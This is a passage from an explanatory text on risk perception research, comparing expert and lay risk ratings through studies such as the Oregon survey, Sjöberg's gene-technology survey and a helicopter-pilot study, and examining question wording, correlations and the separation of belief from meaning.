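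Some of the hazards that the experts ranked higher fit too. Nearly everyone uses electricity, and many people swim or have X-rays, so even a small chance of death for each person can add up to a large national total.

This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. League members may have been thinking of national totals but overestimated how many climbers and hunters die. That is quite possible, since people tend to overestimate rare causes of death, and it would make the gap a difference of belief. A per-participant reading would also go against the survey's instruction to consider society as a whole.

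Spray cans don't fit the denominator explanation. League members ranked them 14th and the experts 26th, but spray cans were ordinary household products, so counting deaths per user should not have raised their rank much. Nuclear power also needs a separate explanation. The students' ratings suggest one, since estimates of disaster deaths mattered for activities of that kind. To test the denominator explanation properly, researchers would have to ask experts and laypeople to estimate both the national death total and an individual's chance of dying, then see which estimate each group's risk ratings follow.

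### Answer formats and reference points

Two surveys can ask for the same quantity, with the same denominator, and still get very different numbers. In *Judged Lethality*, Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) asked laypeople how deadly various conditions are, using four mathematically equivalent questions. One group estimated deaths per 100,000 cases. A second learned how many people had the condition and estimated how many died. A third estimated how many people survive for each one who dies, and a fourth learned how many died and estimated how many survived.

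The influenza estimates given earlier, 393 and 6 deaths per 100,000 cases, came from the first two questions. Converted to the same rate, the answers were 26 when the question asked for survivors per death and 511 when it asked for the number of survivors. The table gives the converted answers for five other conditions, using figures that Slovic and colleagues reported.

| Condition | Actual rate | Asked for number of survivors | Asked for deaths per 100,000 cases | Asked for number of deaths | Asked for survivors per death |
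|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 800 | 5,666 | 487 | 101 | 52 |
| Tuberculosis | 1,535 | 8,520 | 852 | 1,783 | 188 |
| Car accidents | 2,500 | 6,813 | 6,195 | 3,272 | 31 |
| Strokes | 11,765 | 24,758 | 11,011 | 4,648 | 181 |
| Cancer | 37,500 | 21,749 | 10,889 | 10,475 | 160 |

People would seem to badly underestimate how often car accidents kill those they injure if a survey asked only for survivors per death. They would seem to overestimate it if the survey asked for the number of survivors, because the death rate implied by the average answer was about 220 times as high in that format. The order of the conditions was much more stable. Fischhoff and MacGregor found similar orders in all four formats, and these roughly matched the order in public health statistics.

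Lichtenstein and colleagues found a similar result in their anchoring experiment on causes of death, which gave students the number of deaths from either motor vehicle accidents or electrocution as a reference point. Students given the larger figure, for motor vehicle accidents, made higher average estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, but the two groups' averages correlated 0.98 on a logarithmic scale.

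In the Oregon survey, experts and laypeople answered in the same format. The comparison may still be unfair, because someone who works with death rates every day may be less sensitive to the format than someone who has never used one. But the risk of an unfair comparison is greater when an author takes the experts' number from one survey and the public's from another. Format alone could then produce a sixtyfold gap, which is especially worrying for very small probabilities, such as estimates of the risk of human extinction.

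People can also judge a risk to be larger on one measure and smaller on another. Slovic and colleagues described a study in which people read one of two manufacturer's leaflets about an unnamed drug (an oral contraceptive), one written for patients and the other for doctors. Readers of the patients' leaflet thought users were 5.1 times as likely as non-users to die from blood clots, while readers of the doctors' leaflet thought they were 2.5 times as likely. But readers of the patients' leaflet put the overall death rate lower, at 1 in 40,000 instead of 1 in 2,000. Which leaflet made the drug seem more dangerous depends on whether you ask about relative or absolute risk.

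### One year or a lifetime

Small risks add up over time. If an event has probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent occasions, the probability that it happens at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Slovic and colleagues applied this to driving. A fatal accident occurred about once in every 3.5 million person-trips, and a disabling injury about once in every 100,000. Over 50 years, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of death rises to about 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury to 33%. In a pilot study, people who considered a lifetime of driving were more favourable to seat belts and air bags than people who considered one trip at a time. The study measured attitudes to safety equipment, not risk ratings, but the period people consider could plausibly affect their ratings too.

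Disagreement can look much larger than it is when the answers being compared cover different periods. The Reactor Safety Study put the odds against its worst credible accident at about 2,000,000 to 1 for the coming year. If the risk stays constant, that becomes about 1 in 40,000 over 50 years. Suppose a survey asks the public about a reactor accident "in your lifetime" and compares the answers with an engineer's annual probability. A layperson who agreed exactly with the engineer would appear to think the accident 50 times more likely.

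A question that specifies the period can still leave respondents guessing whether to report an average. Slovic and colleagues mentioned a calculation that one airliner take-off or landing shortens a passenger's life expectancy by an average of 15 minutes, but almost all passengers lose no time and a very few lose decades. They also cited a study in which lung cancer patients considering surgery were as concerned about dying during the operation as about its effect on their life expectancy. Two treatments with the same average life expectancy could look very different to a patient concerned about surviving the next month.

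The same ambiguity affects questions about hazards that can cause disasters. Deaths "per year" might mean deaths in a typical year, when no disaster happens, or the average over a period long enough to include one. For the invented chemical plant, the typical year has 10 deaths, the long-run average is 15, and the worst year has more than 50,000. Three people could give those three answers and still agree about everything that might happen at the plant.

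### What the correlations can show

Artifacts can come from the analysis as well as the question. In *Rating the Risks*, average ratings correlated with annual deaths at 0.92 for the experts and 0.62 for League members, and much of the argument about what experts mean by "risk" depends on these correlations.

Average answers are usually closer to the facts than individual answers, because individual errors cancel out. Lichtenstein and colleagues asked 111 students and 77 League members which of two causes of death was more likely, and how many times more likely. Across 101 pairs, the average answers correlated 0.69 with the true ratios for students and 0.75 for League members, on a logarithmic scale. The median correlations for individuals were 0.45 and 0.51, and the lowest student correlation was slightly negative.

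A simple model shows how this might affect the expert panel. Suppose each expert's rating is a shared judgement plus a personal error, and that the errors are independent and vary as much as the shared judgement does. If one expert's ratings have a correlation of $r$ with annual deaths, the average of $n$ experts' ratings has a correlation of

$$r_n = r\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+1/n}}$$

With 15 experts and a group correlation of 0.92, $r$ is about 0.67. The real experts may have been more consistent than this, but the group figure is compatible with individuals whose judgments followed annual deaths only moderately. Group size doesn't explain why the experts' correlation was higher than the League's, because averaging across 40 League members should have raised the League's correlation slightly more.

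A correlation over 25 hazards is also imprecise. The usual way to calculate an approximate 95% interval is to convert the correlation to

$$z=\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

then add and subtract $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, where $n$ is now the number of hazards, and convert the two results back. For the experts, $z$ is 1.59 and the margin is 0.42, which gives an interval from 0.82 to 0.96. For League members, the interval runs from 0.30 to 0.82. The two barely meet, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole contrast. But the League's true correlation could have been anything from weak to strong.

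These intervals are calculated as if the hazards were independent and drawn at random from a larger set. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the researchers chose the hazards and several resemble each other, such as motorcycles and motor vehicles. It is greater still for the student study, where a correlation of zero across the 14 activities has an interval from about −0.53 to 0.53 on the same assumptions. That study found no relationship with annual deaths, which is striking but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

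A group's estimates can also correlate highly with the true figures and still be badly wrong. In the anchoring experiment, the students' average estimates correlated about 0.9 with official death counts on a logarithmic scale. Yet they thought cancer killed about twice as many people as heart disease, when heart disease killed more than twice as many as cancer. Lichtenstein and colleagues pointed out that the death counts varied by a factor of more than 800,000. Over a range that wide, people can get a high correlation mostly by knowing that common diseases kill many more people than botulism or fireworks.

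Finally, experts' ratings might follow annual deaths because those are the figures they know. A risk assessor who has to rate 30 hazards on a vague scale may fall back on death statistics, even if they think risk includes more than deaths. A League member who has never seen those statistics has to use something else. If experts do this, their 0.92 correlation with annual deaths reflects which figures they knew as well as what they mean by "risk". Researchers could check by giving everyone the same death statistics before asking for ratings. If the gap between the groups closed, much of it probably came from unequal knowledge.

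### Using the same word for different problems

Fischhoff argued that people who seem to disagree about a risk may be speaking different languages or solving different problems. He thought the experts themselves lacked a settled language. Formal risk analysis was fairly new in 1989, and its practitioners were only beginning to agree on how to define risk and disagreed about other basic terms.

One of Fischhoff's examples was the word "voluntary". Experts and laypeople generally agreed on how voluntary the risks of skiing and food preservatives were, but each group was divided about commercial aviation, handguns, prescription antibiotics and home appliances. Respondents may have pictured different people, since flying is voluntary for someone going on holiday but perhaps not for someone whose job requires it. Even the technical word "exposure" has an agreed meaning for medical X-rays but not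 for handguns. In such cases, Fischhoff wrote, the disagreements within the expert and lay groups can be as large as those between them. Comparing only the two groups' averages would hide the disagreements within each group.

Two people could agree on every probability and death toll, yet answer "Is this risk acceptable?" differently because they have different alternatives in mind. Fischhoff pointed out that people accept a risk only as part of an option, and the best option need not be the safest. Saccharin may seem unacceptable to someone who compares it with having no artificial sweetener, but acceptable to someone who compares it with another sweetener that seems costlier and riskier. Nuclear power may look good compared with other ways of generating electricity, but worse when energy conservation is also an option.

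Respondents may also disagree about which activities count as part of a technology. For nuclear power, some might count only the risks of the reactors, while others include those of mining fuel and disposing of waste. Fischhoff noted that much of the dispute over competing energy technologies concerned whether to count the risks of their back-up energy sources. He also suggested counting worry as a harm, since people who fear an accident suffer even if it never happens. A respondent who included worry could reasonably give nuclear power a higher risk rating than someone who counted only deaths.

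More precise wording makes a question clearer, but it can also make it harder to answer. Fischhoff contrasted the vague question "is your job too risky?" with one about how much extra pay a worker should get for a 10% increase in the yearly probability of an injury. He defined the injury as one that needed at least a day in hospital but caused no permanent disability. Few people have thought about their jobs in these terms, so respondents may invent an answer on the spot. He recommended first finding out what respondents already assume, so that the question can spell out only what they would otherwise get wrong. Researchers can also split a hard question into simpler ones, or give people time to discuss it and think it over.

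A survey about skiing could ask, "In an average winter, how many of every 100,000 Americans who ski will die in a skiing accident?" Experts and laypeople might still give different answers, but they would be estimating the same thing. Before treating a gap between two groups as evidence about what they mean by "risk", check that the question specified:

- the harm, including whether delayed deaths, injuries and environmental damage count, and which parts of the technology to include
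- the population, and whether to give a total for everyone or a rate per participant, per hour or per mile
- the period, such as one trip, the next year or a lifetime
- whether to describe a typical year, a long-run average or the worst case
- the scale, including its unit, any reference number, and whether both groups answered in the same format

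## Checking who the experts were and how they rate

Even a well-worded question gives a misleading comparison if the wrong people answer it as experts. The claim that experts equate risk with annual deaths is based on the answers of just 15 risk assessors.

### The 15 risk assessors

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, thought it highly unlikely that these 15 people had expert knowledge of all 30 hazards. A professional assessor of chemical risks may know no more about mountain climbing than a member of the League of Women Voters. For many hazards, then, the survey probably compared two groups without expert knowledge, one of which was used to working with risk statistics. The results may show how risk assessors understand the word "risk", but not how surgeons, pilots or reactor engineers do.

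The panel's average ratings would not show practitioners' views even if the panel included a few practitioners. If one of the 15 members worked in nuclear power and gave it half the rating that the others all gave, the average would fall by only about 3%.

Wright and colleagues point out that the experts rated 26 of the 30 items higher than any of the three lay groups did, though people often remember the survey as showing that experts see less risk than the public. The higher ratings don't show that the experts were more worried, because the scale had no upper limit and the experts used a much wider range of numbers.

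Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein restated their conclusion more cautiously in 1985, writing that "most experts equate risk with something akin to yearly fatalities". "Most" allows for exceptions, and "something akin to" could cover expected deaths as well as recorded ones. But the conclusion still rested on the same 15 people, who were too few and too mixed to support a claim about most experts.

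### Nine comparisons of experts and laypeople

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had by then compared expert and lay judgements, including the Oregon survey. They found little empirical evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately.

| Year | Experts | What they judged | Experts compared with laypeople |
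|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 15 risk assessors | The 30 Oregon hazards | Higher ratings for 26 hazards, and closer to annual deaths |
| 1987 | Political risk analysts | The political riskiness of countries | Very similar to undergraduates |
| 1992 | Toxicologists | Chemicals and prescription drugs | Lower; laypeople distrusted chemicals but not drugs, while experts saw similar risks in both |
| 1993 | Nuclear scientists | A radioactive waste repository | Lower |
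| 1993 | Scientists in general | Nuclear waste | Lower |
| 1995 | Toxicologists | Chemicals, in Canada | Lower |
| 1997 | Aquatic scientists | Ecological risks to water environments | Lower |
| 1999 | Computer scientists | The millennium bug, in the Netherlands | Lower |
| 2000 | Loss-prevention managers | Hazardous events in North Sea oil and gas production | More similar than different |

The experts gave lower ratings in six of the nine studies, but Rowe and Wright still found little evidence of a difference. They objected that the experts in the later studies also differed from the laypeople socially and demographically, so expertise might not have caused the gap. This is a reason to doubt that expertise has an effect, but it doesn't show that there is none.

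Only the Oregon researchers had compared both groups' ratings with real frequencies, and Wright and colleagues doubted that this was a fair test of accuracy, because nobody had made it clear to the lay respondents that their ratings would be judged against death rates. The experts seem to have estimated the size of each risk, while laypeople may have judged the hazard's qualities.

This criticism weakens one Oregon claim but supports another. If laypeople were answering a different question, their lower correlations with annual deaths don't show that they knew less. But the two groups would then have understood "risk" differently, as the Oregon researchers had suggested.

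### How age, sex and education can look like expertise

Risk ratings vary with age, sex, education, social class and culture, and experts are rarely typical of the public in these respects. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) cites a 2002 Dutch survey about the millennium bug as an example. Men made up 93% of the experts and 63% of the laypeople. The experts averaged 38 years old and the laypeople 48, and 88% of the experts were highly educated, compared with 41% of the laypeople.

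A made-up example shows how this could create an expert effect. Suppose that men rate the millennium bug at 40 out of 100 and women at 60, whether or not they know anything about computers. With the Dutch proportions of men and women, the two averages would be

$$\text{experts: } 0.93 \times 40 + 0.07 \times 60 = 41.4$$

$$\text{laypeople: } 0.63 \times 40 + 0.37 \times 60 = 47.4$$

The experts would rate the risk six points lower than the laypeople, and none of the gap would come from expertise. Differences in age and education between the two groups could widen or cancel this gap.

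The same calculation shows that the 30-percentage-point difference in the share of men between the two groups can produce a gap only 30% as large as the difference between men and women. A large gap between experts and laypeople would require a very large difference between men and women, or contributions from other characteristics.

*Gene Technology in the Eyes of the Public and Experts* (Sjöberg, 2004) surveyed 469 members of the Swedish public and 49 experts. The experts rated the risk of genetically modified food 1.4 standard deviations lower than the public did, and differences in sex and age could not account for this gap. Sjöberg did not mention adjusting for education, so it could explain some of the gap. But sex, age and education together explained only about 4% of the variation in the public's willingness to buy modified food, and 11% of the variation in its general acceptance.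 These are attitudes rather than risk ratings, but they suggest that education wouldn't explain most of the gap either.

Matching experts to the public on age, sex and education can also make them unrepresentative of their profession. Computer experts, for example, were typically young, well-educated men. Matching makes sense for testing whether expertise changes people's ratings, but an unmatched sample is better for finding out what the profession thinks.

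### Underwriters and students

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, tried to give experts a fairer test of accuracy. They compared life insurance underwriters, who assess applicants' risk of dying, with university students as the laypeople. They asked both groups directly about the frequency of death and avoided the word "risk".

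Both groups estimated two probabilities for a range of potentially lethal events. The marginal probability is a person's chance of dying from a condition. The conditional probability is the chance of dying from it for someone who has it. They are related by

$$P(\text{die of } X) = P(\text{get } X) \times P(\text{die of } X \mid \text{get } X)$$

For instance, if 1 person in 1,000 gets a disease and it kills 1 in 10 of those who get it, the conditional probability of death is 1 in 10 and the marginal probability is 1 in 10,000. The chief underwriter said the conditional judgement reflected the core of his everyday work. In a second task, both groups chose the deadlier event in each pair and estimated how many times deadlier it was.

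Underwriters and students both put the events in roughly the right order, but both overestimated the two probabilities. The students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. In the paired comparisons, the underwriters tended to be better at choosing the deadlier event, although this could have been chance, and they were significantly better at judging how many times deadlier it was. Both groups still underestimated these ratios. Someone making this error might think one disease is 10 times as deadly as another when it is really 100 times as deadly.

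The underwriters' advantage was therefore small. We might expect this if much of the contrast in the Oregon survey came from how the groups understood "risk", since here everyone was estimating the same thing. But the two studies also used different experts and hazards, so their results aren't directly comparable.

Wright and colleagues explained the small advantage with a framework from Bolger and Wright (1994), who expected experts to judge well only if the task resembled their work and their work gave them usable feedback. American weather forecasters meet both conditions, because they give probabilities for rain every day and soon find out whether it rained. Underwriters may wait 20 years to learn that they misjudged an applicant. Supervisors assess trainee underwriters on how closely they agree with senior ones, so trainees can learn to match their seniors' judgments without becoming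 more accurate.

Feedback also helps only if people pay attention to it. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but in one study they judged the frequency of certain hands no better than laypeople did. Wright and colleagues suggested that experts may get no feedback at all for major nuclear accidents.

### Experienced and trainee pilots

Thomson and colleagues studied helicopter pilots, a group of experts who do get feedback. After an accident, every unit received a report on its causes, which the pilots discussed. The researchers also matched their two groups more closely than earlier researchers had. They compared 36 experienced pilots with 28 trainees, all Turkish men who had attended the same military academy and army aviation school. The experienced pilots had flown an average of 2,412 hours and the trainees 55.

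Both groups rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. The table shows seven of them, with each kind's share of the incidents in the accident record. Asterisks mark differences that the researchers found statistically significant.

| Incident | Share of recorded incidents (%) | Pilots' average rating | Trainees' average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a wire, water or the ground in very low flight | 11.1 | 81.0 | 82.0 |
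| Hydraulic system failure | 7.4 | 49.4 | 60.2* |
| Tail rotor shaft breakage | 3.7 | 81.3 | 74.8 |
| Main rotor blade failure | 2.5 | 60.4 | 76.9* |
| Lightning strike | 0 | 48.5 | 68.9* |
| Bird strike | 0 | 30.3 | 46.3* |
| Electrical system failure | 0 | 29.6 | 49.8* |

Across all 13 incidents, the ratings averaged 59 for pilots and 65 for trainees. The largest differences were for incidents that were rare or absent from the record. The researchers suggested that instructors discuss common and rare causes of accidents at similar length, which might lead trainees to overestimate the rare ones.

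The pilots' ratings were also closer to the recorded frequencies than the trainees' were. The average correlation for an individual was 0.29 among pilots and −0.04 among trainees. The Oregon survey correlated group averages, and doing the same here gives 0.47 for pilots and 0.26 for trainees. Both are far below the Oregon experts' 0.92, and with only 13 incidents, neither can be confidently distinguished from zero.

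A correlation with frequency alone may be low because the pilots also considered how bad each incident would be. After removing the effect of frequency, the researchers found an average correlation of 0.43 between a pilot's risk rating and his judgement of how likely the incident was to injure or kill someone. This suggests that the pilots combined probability and consequences, as a calculation of expected annual deaths does. They also relied on more than the accident record, since they gave lightning an average rating of 48.5 even though it had no recorded incidents.

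The study provides less evidence on whether the pilots counted dread or catastrophic potential, because neither was among the 15 characteristics they rated. The characteristics that predicted the pilots' risk ratings were mostly practical, such as altitude and flying at night. Stress and crew coordination were more often predictors for trainees. But the researchers searched the 15 characteristics for predictors separately for each incident, in groups of 36 and 28 people, so some of these results are probably due to chance.

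The matching also had limits. The pilots were 27 to 41 years old and the trainees 22 to 24, so the more experienced group was also older. The trainees were not laypeople either, because they were taking courses on flight safety and emergencies. An untrained group might have differed more from the pilots.

People with more flying hours also chose the risky option more often in five imagined situations, such as flying in bad weather to catch a flight home (a correlation of 0.42). This figure combines pilots and trainees, so it may mainly reflect the difference between the two groups. Choosing a risky option also differs from rating risk, since someone can recognise a danger and accept it.

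### Sjöberg's case that experts rate like the public

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, argued in a 2002 paper and several later ones that experts' ratings depend on the same kinds of factors as the public's, not only on objective facts. In *Risk communication between experts and the public* (2007), he wrote that the Oregon claim had "achieved the status of an urban legend" because people believed it without checking the evidence. He objected that the panel was small and lacked specialists. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), he argued that experts also rate risks at the same level as the public does, except for risks they are responsible for managing.

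His Swedish survey of gene technology provides some of the data. He asked respondents about the risk of modified food to themselves (personal risk) and to others (general risk), then correlated their answers with five factors. Unlike the Oregon group's dread factor, his dread factor measured only fear, and severity was a separate factor.

| Factor | Personal risk, public | Personal risk, experts | General risk, public | General risk, experts |
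|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| New risk | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.31 | −0.06 |
| Interfering with nature | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Immoral risk | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Severity of consequences | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.08 |

For personal risk, the experts' correlations are as high as the public's. This is good evidence that experts' feelings and moral views are related to their ratings.

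The results for general risk are much less favourable to Sjöberg. Among the experts, only immoral risk had a substantial correlation. Those for interference with nature and severity were also near zero, although Sjöberg wrote that the low correlations were for dread and new risk, the two traditional factors. The Oregon survey asked about risk to society as a whole, which is closer to general than to personal risk. On this more comparable question, Sjöberg's experts look more like the Oregon panel than his conclusion suggests.

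With only 49 experts, these correlations are imprecise. The experts' 0.08 for severity has a 95% interval from about −0.21 to 0.35, which is below the public's 0.40 to 0.54. For dread, the experts' interval of −0.27 to 0.29 includes the public's 0.19, so the survey can't show whether dread matters less to experts when they rate general risk.

Similar correlations also don't prove that experts and laypeople give a factor the same weight. If a one-point rise in dread goes with a rise of $b$ points in the risk rating, the correlation is

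$$r = b \times \frac{\text{standard deviation of dread}}{\text{standard deviation of risk ratings}}$$

Suppose that dread has a standard deviation of 1.5 in both groups. If $b$ is 10 for laypeople and their risk ratings have a standard deviation of 30, the correlation is 0.5. If $b$ is 2 for experts and their risk ratings have a standard deviation of 6, the correlation is also 0.5. The correlations would be equal even though experts' risk ratings rose only a fifth as much as laypeople's for each extra point of dread.

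In addition, the Oregon researchers mostly compared the average ratings of different hazards, whereas Sjöberg compared different people's ratings of one technology. Two engineers might both rate cars well above reactors because cars kill more people each year, but one might rate reactors slightly higher than the other does because she is more anxious.

This also helps explain a dispute about how well the Oregon group's factors predict risk ratings. Sjöberg objected that the factors explain about 70% of the variation in average ratings but only around 20% in individual data (Sjöberg, 2000, *Factors in Risk Perception*). *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm*, a study of residents of Santiago, Chile, separated two reasons for such a drop. The factors explained less when the researchers used individual ratings instead of averages, and less again when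 they looked at differences between people instead of hazards. The two effects were about the same size. The factors can therefore explain differences between hazards well even if they explain differences between people poorly.

Suppose Sjöberg is right that experts use the same factors as the public, and that they also give them the same weight. Would their different views of modified food be enough to explain their lower risk ratings? His figures allow a rough check. The experts scored lower than the public on all five factors, by between 1.02 and 1.73 standard deviations. Multiplying each gap by the factor's weight in the public's ratings of general risk, in the order of the table, gives

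$$0.016(1.02) - 0.078(1.21) + 0.174(1.73) + 0.292(1.49) + 0.176(1.56) \approx 0.93$$

If the experts had weighted the five factors as the public did, their risk ratings would have been about 0.9 standard deviations lower than the public's, or about two thirds of the actual gap of 1.4. This is approximate, because the actual gap comes from a slightly different measure of risk and the five factors explained just 30% of the variation in the public's ratings. The rest of the gap could come from different weights or from something the survey left out.

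Interference with nature and immorality account for about 0.74 of the 0.93 gap, and severity for only 0.27 (new risk slightly reduces the total). Even if both groups use the same weights, much of the gap might remain after better estimates of the harm, because the public also objects to modified food on moral grounds.

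## Separating meaning from belief when practitioners give lower ratings

Practitioners who give disasters less weight than the public does would rate a technology as less risky even if both groups agreed about everything it might do. So if practitioners rate it at 2 and the public rates it at 6, the gap doesn't show that practitioners underestimate the risk or that the public exaggerates it, unless both groups turn their beliefs into a number in the same way. To the extent that the gap comes from a difference in weighting, the practitioners' apparent underestimation is a measurement artifact. To find out how much of the gap this explains, researchers have to ask both groups what they believe the technology might do as well as how risky they think it is.

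### Four questions and a simple model

In *Risk Perceptions*, Bostrom (1997) pointed out that experts' risk assessments will disagree unless the experts agree on the probability of harm, its size, and how to combine the two. One expert may go by the worst possible outcome and another by the average loss. The same is true when researchers compare practitioners with the public, so they need four answers from each respondent, in the same format for both groups:

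- how risky the hazard is, on a scale with fixed end points
- how many deaths a year it causes on average over a long period, including any disasters
- how likely a stated disaster is in the next year, such as a reactor accident that releases radiation beyond the site
- how many people that disaster would kill

A simple model of a risk rating $R$ is

$$R = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

where $x_1$ is a score for expected annual deaths and $x_2$ is a score for disaster, which researchers calculate in the same way for everyone from the answers about its probability and size. The scores represent what a group believes. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ represent how much each belief counts towards the rating, and so what the group means by "risk". Expected annual deaths already include a disaster's average contribution, so someone who equates risk with expected annual deaths has a $w_2$ of zero. A positive $w_2$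 is extra weight for disasters.

Suppose that both groups give an invented hazard a score of 2 for annual deaths, with a weight of 0.5. The public gives disaster a score of 6 and a weight of 0.8, while practitioners give it a score of 4 and a weight of 0.2. The groups can agree about annual deaths and still disagree about the disaster, because a very unlikely disaster adds little to the average. Their ratings are

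$$\text{public: } 0.5 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 6 = 5.8$$

$$\text{practitioners: } 0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 4 = 1.8$$

To divide the gap of 4.0 between belief and meaning, combine each group's beliefs with the other group's weights.

| | Public's weights | Practitioners' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Public's beliefs | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Practitioners' beliefs | 4.2 | 1.8 |

If the public kept its weights but adopted the practitioners' beliefs, its rating would fall from 5.8 to 4.2. Belief therefore explains 1.6 points of the 4.0-point gap at the public's weights, and meaning explains the other 2.4. If practitioners kept their weights but adopted the public's beliefs, their rating would rise only from 1.8 to 2.2, so at their weights, belief explains 0.4 points and meaning explains 3.6.

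### Why the split depends on the base

Belief accounts for 40% of the gap when disaster has a weight of 0.8 and 10% when it has a weight of 0.2. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because a disagreement about disaster changes a rating more when the rater cares more about disasters. The groups' disaster scores differ by 2, which changes the rating by 1.6 points at the higher weight and 0.4 at the lower.

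The remaining 1.2 points exist only because the groups differ in both their beliefs and their weights. Using the public's weights counts those points as belief, and using the practitioners' weights counts them as meaning. Averaging the two results gives 1.0 for belief and 3.0 for meaning, but splitting the 1.2 points equally is only a convention.

The better base depends on what you want to know. A government asking how much public concern would fall if people accepted the practitioners' estimates should use the public's weights, which give a fall of 1.6. Someone asking how much the practitioners' rating would rise if they accepted the public's estimates should use the practitioners' weights, which give a rise of 0.4. A researcher who only wants to describe the gap should report both splits. In this example, meaning explains more of the gap than belief does at either base.

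### Estimating the weights

Researchers can't work out a group's weights from one hazard, because many pairs of weights would produce the same rating. Suppose both groups also score a dangerous sport at 4 for annual deaths and 0 for disaster, and give it a risk rating of 2.0. Each group's weight on annual deaths must then be 0.5, which contributes 1.0 to its rating of the original hazard. The remaining 4.8 of the public's rating comes from its disaster score of 6, so its weight on disaster is 0.8. The remaining 0.8 of the practitioners' rating comes from their disaster score of 4, so their weight on disaster is 0.2.

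Real respondents aren't this consistent, so researchers need many hazards and a regression for each group. Overlapping predictors are a problem here too, because hazards that kill many people in a disaster may also kill many in an ordinary year. The experiment with invented hazards that Slovic and colleagues proposed would avoid this, because researchers could vary annual deaths and disasters separately.

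Careless answers can also make belief look less important than it is. Random errors in people's disaster estimates weaken the relationship between those estimates and their risk ratings, so a regression tends to underestimate the weight on disaster. If it put the public's weight at 0.4 instead of 0.8, belief would seem to explain only 0.8 of the gap. The rest of belief's share would be counted as unexplained, and a researcher might mistake it for a difference in meaning.

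The earlier check on Sjöberg's figures for genetically modified food completed half of this procedure, using the public's weights. With those weights, the groups' different scores on five factors accounted for about 0.9 of the 1.4 standard deviations between their ratings. The other half requires the experts' weights, which Sjöberg did not estimate. Four of the five factors had almost no correlation with the experts' ratings of general risk, so differences in belief would probably explain less of the gap with the experts' weights.

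### Evidence for different weights

The best evidence for an artifact comes from the original Oregon survey. All four groups described the hazards similarly on nine characteristics, but only the lay groups' risk ratings followed those descriptions. In the model, the groups had similar scores but different weights. We would expect this if the experts recognised that a hazard was catastrophic but left that out of their risk ratings.

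People who agree on the nine characteristics can still expect very different death tolls, though, and a panel of risk assessors is weak evidence of the weights that reactor engineers would use.

In Scientific American's *When Assessing Novel Risks, Facts Are Not Enough* (2019), Fischhoff later described asking experts and laypeople about ordinary years and disastrous years separately. He and his colleagues had first asked laypeople to estimate annual death tolls and noticed that strong opponents of nuclear power thought it killed very few people. They suspected that they had defined risk too narrowly, so they asked new questions about what risk meant to people. The opponents saw a greater potential for widespread catastrophe, and the same pattern held for other technologies.

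When the researchers put the same questions to technical experts, the experts saw less potential for disaster in nuclear power than laypeople did, and laypeople gave more weight to a very bad year. As in the invented example, the two groups agreed about annual deaths but differed on both the disaster score and its weight.

But Fischhoff gave no figures for the experts and didn't say how many there were or which study they took part in. It is also unclear whether they thought a disaster was less likely than laypeople did, or expected it to kill fewer people. His account supports the view that meaning and belief both contributed to the gap over nuclear power, but we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

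A survey of toxicologists and laypeople provides a small piece of evidence because one of its questions stated the probability. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarises the survey, published in full in 1992, of 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. When asked whether a chemical that gave people a 1 in 10,000,000 lifetime chance of cancer was too small a risk to worry about, about 30% of the public did not agree that it was. If they accepted the number, they can't have been worried because they thought cancer was more likely than that. They may have given even a tiny chance of cancer a lot of weight, although some may have distrusted the number or had no feel for how small it was.

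Other answers in the same survey showed a clear difference of belief. Fewer than half of the Portland respondents, and fewer than a quarter of a national sample, recognised that exposure to a carcinogen does not make a person likely to get cancer. In a later Canadian survey, more than 80% of toxicologists rejected the idea that an exposed person will probably get cancer. Someone who thinks that any exposure will probably cause cancer has good reason to rate chemicals as very risky, whatever they mean by "risk".

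### Hazards in the experts' own field

Sjöberg argued that experts rate risks about as high as the public does, except for risks they are responsible for managing, which they rate far lower. A general professional definition of risk can't explain that exception, because people who equate risk with annual deaths would presumably apply that definition to other people's hazards as well as their own.

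In Sjöberg's gene-technology survey, the public and experts rated 46 hazards from 0 (no risk at all) to 7 (a very large risk). For risk to people in general, the public gave modified food an average of 3.46, which put it 21st. The experts gave it 1.17, their lowest average for any hazard. The gap was similar for personal risk, with averages of 3.34 for the public and 1.15 for the experts. For hazards unrelated to gene technology, Sjöberg found no significant differences between experts and members of the public of the same sex.

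The experts included only about 34 men and 15 women, so a difference had to reach nearly 0.4 standard deviations among the men, or about 0.5 among the women, to be statistically significant. Smaller real differences could have gone undetected, but any near the 1.4 for modified food should have shown up. The experts were also as pessimistic as the public about the global environment, so they did not see little danger in everything.

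The public and the experts also described modified food very differently. Respondents rated it on 19 characteristics from 1 to 7, and the experts' average was lower on every one. The table shows ten of these characteristics, with the gap between the two groups in standard deviations.

| Characteristic | Public | Experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbs the order of nature | 5.35 | 2.49 | 1.69 |
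| Can have negative effects unknown today | 5.71 | 3.29 | 1.57 |
| Will hurt children and future generations | 4.61 | 2.02 | 1.44 |
| Negative effects hard to reverse | 4.62 | 2.47 | 1.32 |
| Immediate negative consequences | 3.97 | 1.89 | 1.30 |
| Will lead to cancer | 3.94 | 1.93 | 1.23 |
| New and unknown | 5.15 | 4.05 | 0.70 |
| Creates great worry | 5.18 | 4.33 | 0.67 |
| Strongly feared, dreaded | 4.60 | 3.65 | 0.61 |
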